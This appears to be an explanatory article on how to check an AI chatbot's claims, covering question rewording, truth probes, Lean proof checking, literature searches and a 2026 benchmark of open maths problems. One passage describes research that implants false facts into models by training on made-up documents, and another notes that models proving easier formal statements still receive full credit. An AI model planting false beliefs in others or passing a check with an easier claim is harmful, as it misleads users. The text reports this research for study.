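| Guess or knowledge | Ask again, in the same words and in others | A well-learned error survives every rewording |
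| Imitative falsehood or truth | Trace the claim to evidence that doesn't depend on repetition | Many sources copy one another |
| Genuine novelty or new falsehood | Check the proof, or run an experiment and repeat it | The proof or experiment tests a different claim |
| Rediscovery or novelty | Search the literature and, where it is open, the training text | The earlier source is missing from the index or uses other words |

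### Guess or knowledge

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) covers checks that repeat a question and checks that reword it. Some of the methods also put the reworded questions to a second model. Rewording is the harder test because a single phrase in the question can trigger a wrong answer. This happens with people too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

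To measure the effect of rewording, Kim and colleagues asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, factual questions in many wordings and at several randomness settings. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the questions a model first got wrong received a right answer in at least one variation. About ten wordings were enough to sort most questions the same way as the full set of 30.

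Unlike the researchers, an ordinary user has no answer key. A typical question in that 62% got the right answer in only 13% to 17% of its wordings. Someone who tried ten wordings would see one or two right answers among eight or nine wrong ones, and would have no way to tell which were right. The variation would at least be a warning, but it can be a false alarm. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) studies questions that models answer correctly as first worded but wrongly when reworded.

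This check is weakest on errors that survive rewording. Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty. On average, the detectors missed 50% of the errors that persisted even when the model could say "I don't know", though this varied widely between detectors. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) offers an explanation, finding that the scores of four common detection methods matched the consistency of a model's answers much better than their correctness.

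### Imitative falsehood or truth

A reader can trace a claim such as "bats are blind" by following the web pages that repeat it back through their sources to an observation, such as a test of bats' eyesight. If forty pages all rely on one book that gives no source, the reader has found no evidence for the claim.

Kim and colleagues also tested methods that add outside information to correct wrong answers. These methods fixed only about 20% of the persistent errors they flagged, while methods without outside information fixed almost none. Not all of these errors were myths, so the figure is a rough guide to how well tracing works. The researchers suggest that success depends on whether the added text contains the missing fact. If a search returns the popular version, the model gets the same myth again.

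Researchers have also looked for the answer inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers while it processes a statement. To build one, researchers feed the model answers already marked right or wrong, record the numbers at one layer, and average them separately for the two groups. They then measure how far a new answer is from each average. If *d*₁ is its distance from the average right answer and *d*₂ its distance from the average wrong one, the score is

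exp(−*d*₁) / [exp(−*d*₁) + exp(−*d*₂)]

With distances of 2 and 3, the score is about 0.73. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Confidence Manifold* that this rule works about as well as more complicated classifiers. They tested probes on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The scores below show how often each method ranked a right answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

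| Model | Model's probability that the answer is true | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

These results are the best support for the idea that a model can contain information about the truth while its output favours the myth. But on ordinary questions, Qwen2-7B's own probability that an answer was true did about as well as the probe.

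The probes also transferred badly. After training on TruthfulQA alone, they scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets of questions. GPT-2's probe scored 0.50 there, exactly chance, so it may have learned only how TruthfulQA phrases its answers. Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length as the explanation, and their probe worked on new paraphrases of the answers. Training on several sets together raised the transfer scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the larger models, all of which were instruction-trained. No model had more than 14 billion parameters, and the models read answers that the researchers supplied instead of writing their own.

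*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives another reason to think that models represent truth and popular belief differently. A probe for falsehoods that people of a past era believed was nearly perpendicular to the probe for truth. But according to the paper, truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

The most direct evidence against probes comes from *Believe It or Not* (2025), which implanted false facts in models. One method was to train them on made-up documents, which resembles the way a model learns a myth. Standard truth probes scored the implanted falsehoods closer to known truths than to known falsehoods. Probes trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements could still do so for most of them, but not for the most plausible ones.

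A probe also needs examples that people have marked true or false, and these are scarce for unsettled claims. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the usual probes allow only "true" and "false", so they can't handle statements with no definite truth value. A low probe score is a good reason to trace a claim, but claims with high scores still need tracing.

### Genuine novelty or new falsehood

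For a mathematical claim, the most reliable check is a formal proof in a language such as Lean. The author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof as code. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the theorems it has already accepted. Many of those theorems come from Mathlib, a large shared library. The kernel rejects the proof if any step is invalid, however confident the author was.

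As Jiang and colleagues explain, acceptance means that this exact statement follows within a particular logical system and version of the library. A careful checker must also look for the word "sorry", a placeholder that lets an author compile a Lean file before finishing the proof, and for new axioms that assume what the proof was supposed to show.

The kernel can't check whether the statement matches what people meant. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes errors in a widely used set of test problems, including formal versions that cover only non-negative numbers where the original covers all real numbers. A model that proves a much easier version still gets full credit.

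Even careful experts make such mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that researchers translated into Lean, checking the translations by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In seven other cases, the audits found that the original paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The same source reports 511 corrections by 2 October 2026 to a public collection of 3,604 formal statements. These figures don't give an error rate, because one statement may need several corrections.

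*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes that collection, traces such mismatches to three causes: a bad translation, an original that leaves out details, and an original that doesn't express what its author intended. Translation can reveal the last two. For example, several attempts to write Erdős Problem 978 in Lean led mathematicians to refine the problem itself.

AI can help compare a formal statement with the original, as long as it doesn't also judge the proof. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that matches the theorems in a paper to their Lean versions. A language model judges whether two statements mean the same thing, while ordinary code checks whether the proof is complete. The model can therefore wrongly approve a translation, but it can't cause an unproved result to be marked as proved.

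Outside mathematics, the corresponding check is an experiment, and replication matters most when the claim is surprising. Suppose a trial detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports an effect 5% of the time when there is none. A positive result is then 16 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For a striking claim with a 4% chance of being true, one positive trial raises the chance to 40%, and a second, independent one raises it to about 91%.

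A second trial adds much less evidence if it repeats a flaw in the first, such as a badly set scale. An experiment can also test the wrong claim, just as a proof can establish the wrong one. If a gardener gives a new fertilizer to the plants by the sunniest window, the trial may measure the effect of sunlight.

### Rediscovery or novelty

Showing that a claim is new takes a search of the literature, because neither a proof nor an experiment can show it. This search was part of the slowest stage of Google DeepMind's Erdős sweep. In *Beyond Correctness*, Porto (2026) tried to automate it with a system called AViD Journal, which uses a language model to translate a mathematical paper's theorems into Lean and then applies a series of tests to each one.

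| Test, in order | Verdict if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Can one of Lean's six standard automatic methods prove it within 10 or 30 seconds? | Trivial, so not new |
| Is it in Mathlib? | New proof or redundant, depending on how the two proofs compare |
| Is there an equivalent theorem in earlier literature? | Known |
| Is there an earlier theorem that is more general or more specific? | Grey zone, for a person to judge |
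| Did all the earlier tests find nothing? | New statement |

Two further verdicts cover proofs that AViD can't compare, which makes eight in all. To compare proofs, it lists the earlier results that each one uses and calculates

distance = 1 − (results used by both) / (results used by either)

Two proofs that √2 is irrational shared 5 of 18 results, a distance of 0.72. The cutoff is 0.5, so they count as different proofs. Porto had only five pairs for testing this measure and did not use it on real papers, because AViD translated only the papers' statements.

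A theorem's absence from Mathlib is not enough to count it as new. Mathematicians have published many theorems that nobody has translated into Lean, and Mathlib also lacks trivial facts that nobody bothered to add. One of Porto's test statements, that the sum of four even numbers is even, needs no new idea, and a standard method proved it automatically. The triviality test gave the expected result on 22 of 24 statements, and the other two had no clear right answer.

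The test on real papers went badly. Porto selected five preprints whose authors had withdrawn them because the results were already known, and five ordinary papers for comparison. AViD produced Lean files for seven of the ten. Porto checked these by hand and found that only four stated the theorem faithfully, all from the withdrawn group. AViD recognized none of those four as duplicates. Its only match was for a comparison paper whose Lean file covered just half of the theorem.

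During development, Porto found five ways for a file to compile without stating the intended theorem. The file could be empty, define a key term as "true", define the terms but omit the theorem, hide a gap inside a definition, or state only one direction of an "if and only if". Each time Porto added a safeguard against one, another got through.

AViD missed the four duplicates mainly because the earlier results weren't in the two indexes it searched. One index has 9.2 million statements, mostly from preprints, and the other has 8.07 million from journals and textbooks going back to 1826. Porto looked up the 12 earlier works that authors had named when withdrawing their papers, and found none in either index. One was a result that Hardy and Littlewood had proved around 1928. Rediscovered theorems are often old, and the indexes cover old work least well. AViD's verdict of "new statement" therefore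 means only that it found no match in these two indexes.

Porto also had to fix two mistakes that could affect any automated search. AViD labeled a 2012 paper a duplicate of work from 2018, and it matched three of the seven papers to themselves. A search must exclude later work and the paper under review.

### Searching the training text

A literature search shows whether a result is old, and a search of the training text can show whether the model might have copied it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes SimpleTrace, a tool for the second kind of search. It finds the longest passages of an answer that appear word for word in the training text and keeps those with the rarest words. For a 200-token answer, it keeps ten passages and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

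Such a search could have caught the copied phrasing in First Proof if the training text had been available. The search would miss a proof that the model had translated, reworded or put into different notation. It also can't be done for most leading models, because their developers don't publish the training text.

Dates can serve as a substitute. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether models could solve mathematical problems whose solutions had appeared too recently for the models to have learned them. They built a benchmark of 110 problems solved in 2026 and 90 still open, drawn from a collection of 12,151. They then tested seven models on 40 of the solved problems and 10 of the open ones.

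To prevent leaked answers, Yao and colleagues ran each attempt on an isolated system that held no solutions. They also gave the problems neutral labels, deleted any text that showed whether a problem was solved, and rewrote hints in 47 files. The models had to submit a Lean proof, which two independent programs checked, so guessing "yes" or "no" correctly wasn't enough.

An AI system had supplied the key mathematics for half of the 110 solved problems, so even with recent dates, a later model from the same company might have learned from that work. Yao and colleagues also calculated each model's score without problems that its company's models had solved or that were solved before its training ended. For OpenAI's models, that left only 15 of the 40.

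The table gives the number of problems solved out of 40. Each model had three hours per problem, and the researchers prompted it to continue if it stopped early.

| Model | No web access | Only material from before 6 January 2026 | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2 | 0 | 16 |
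| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

After the exclusions, GPT-6.1-sol solved 4 of 15 problems without web access and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 3 of 30. Most successes without the live web came from three fairly easy problems that people had solved with short constructions.

The live-web scores mostly measure how well the models find existing solutions. The models solved problems 181 times with live web access, counting an earlier round without the prompts to continue. In 167 of those attempts, they had opened a page with a known solution. No model solved Erdős Problem 152 in 28 attempts without the live web, but 11 of 14 attempts with it succeeded, each after the model had opened the problem's page or forum thread.

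Yao and colleagues also had difficulty establishing which problems had already been solved. When they reviewed an early version of the benchmark, they removed one problem, number 11.9 in a long-running list of group theory questions, because its answer was already in the literature. They removed another because its supposed solution was wrong, and reclassified four "open" problems that somebody had solved in 2026. They say their search for earlier solutions was not exhaustive, so they may have missed others.

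### One claim, from the cheapest check to the most expensive

Suppose a chatbot tells a beekeeper that bees in blue hives collect more pollen on cloudy days. She has never heard this and finds it hard to believe. Assume the claim has a 4% chance of being true before any trial, and that each trial has the error rates given above.

| Check | Cost | Result | Place of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The chatbot states it flatly | Surprising, with unknown confidence |
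| Ask in ten wordings | Ten minutes | Nine answers agree | Confident and surprising |
| Trace similar claims | An evening | Many pages say bees prefer blue, all based on one leaflet with no measurements | Possibly an imitative falsehood |
| Search journals and ask two specialists | A week | No mention of cloudy days, and both specialists are surprised | Possible novelty or new falsehood |
| Compare 40 hives | A summer | Blue hives collect more | Still more likely false than true, at 40% |
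| Have another team repeat the trial | Another summer | The same result | Probable genuine novelty, at about 91% |
| Publish the result | A few months | A reader sends in a 1961 thesis with the same finding | Confident rediscovery |

If the model had given six different colours across the ten wordings, the claim would have been an uncertain guess, and the beekeeper could have stopped checking after ten minutes. She might still have painted one hive, since a tin of paint costs little.

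The thesis shows that the claim isn't new, but it also makes the claim more likely to be true. Its measurements of the bees predate the chatbot by decades, so they amount to a third trial.
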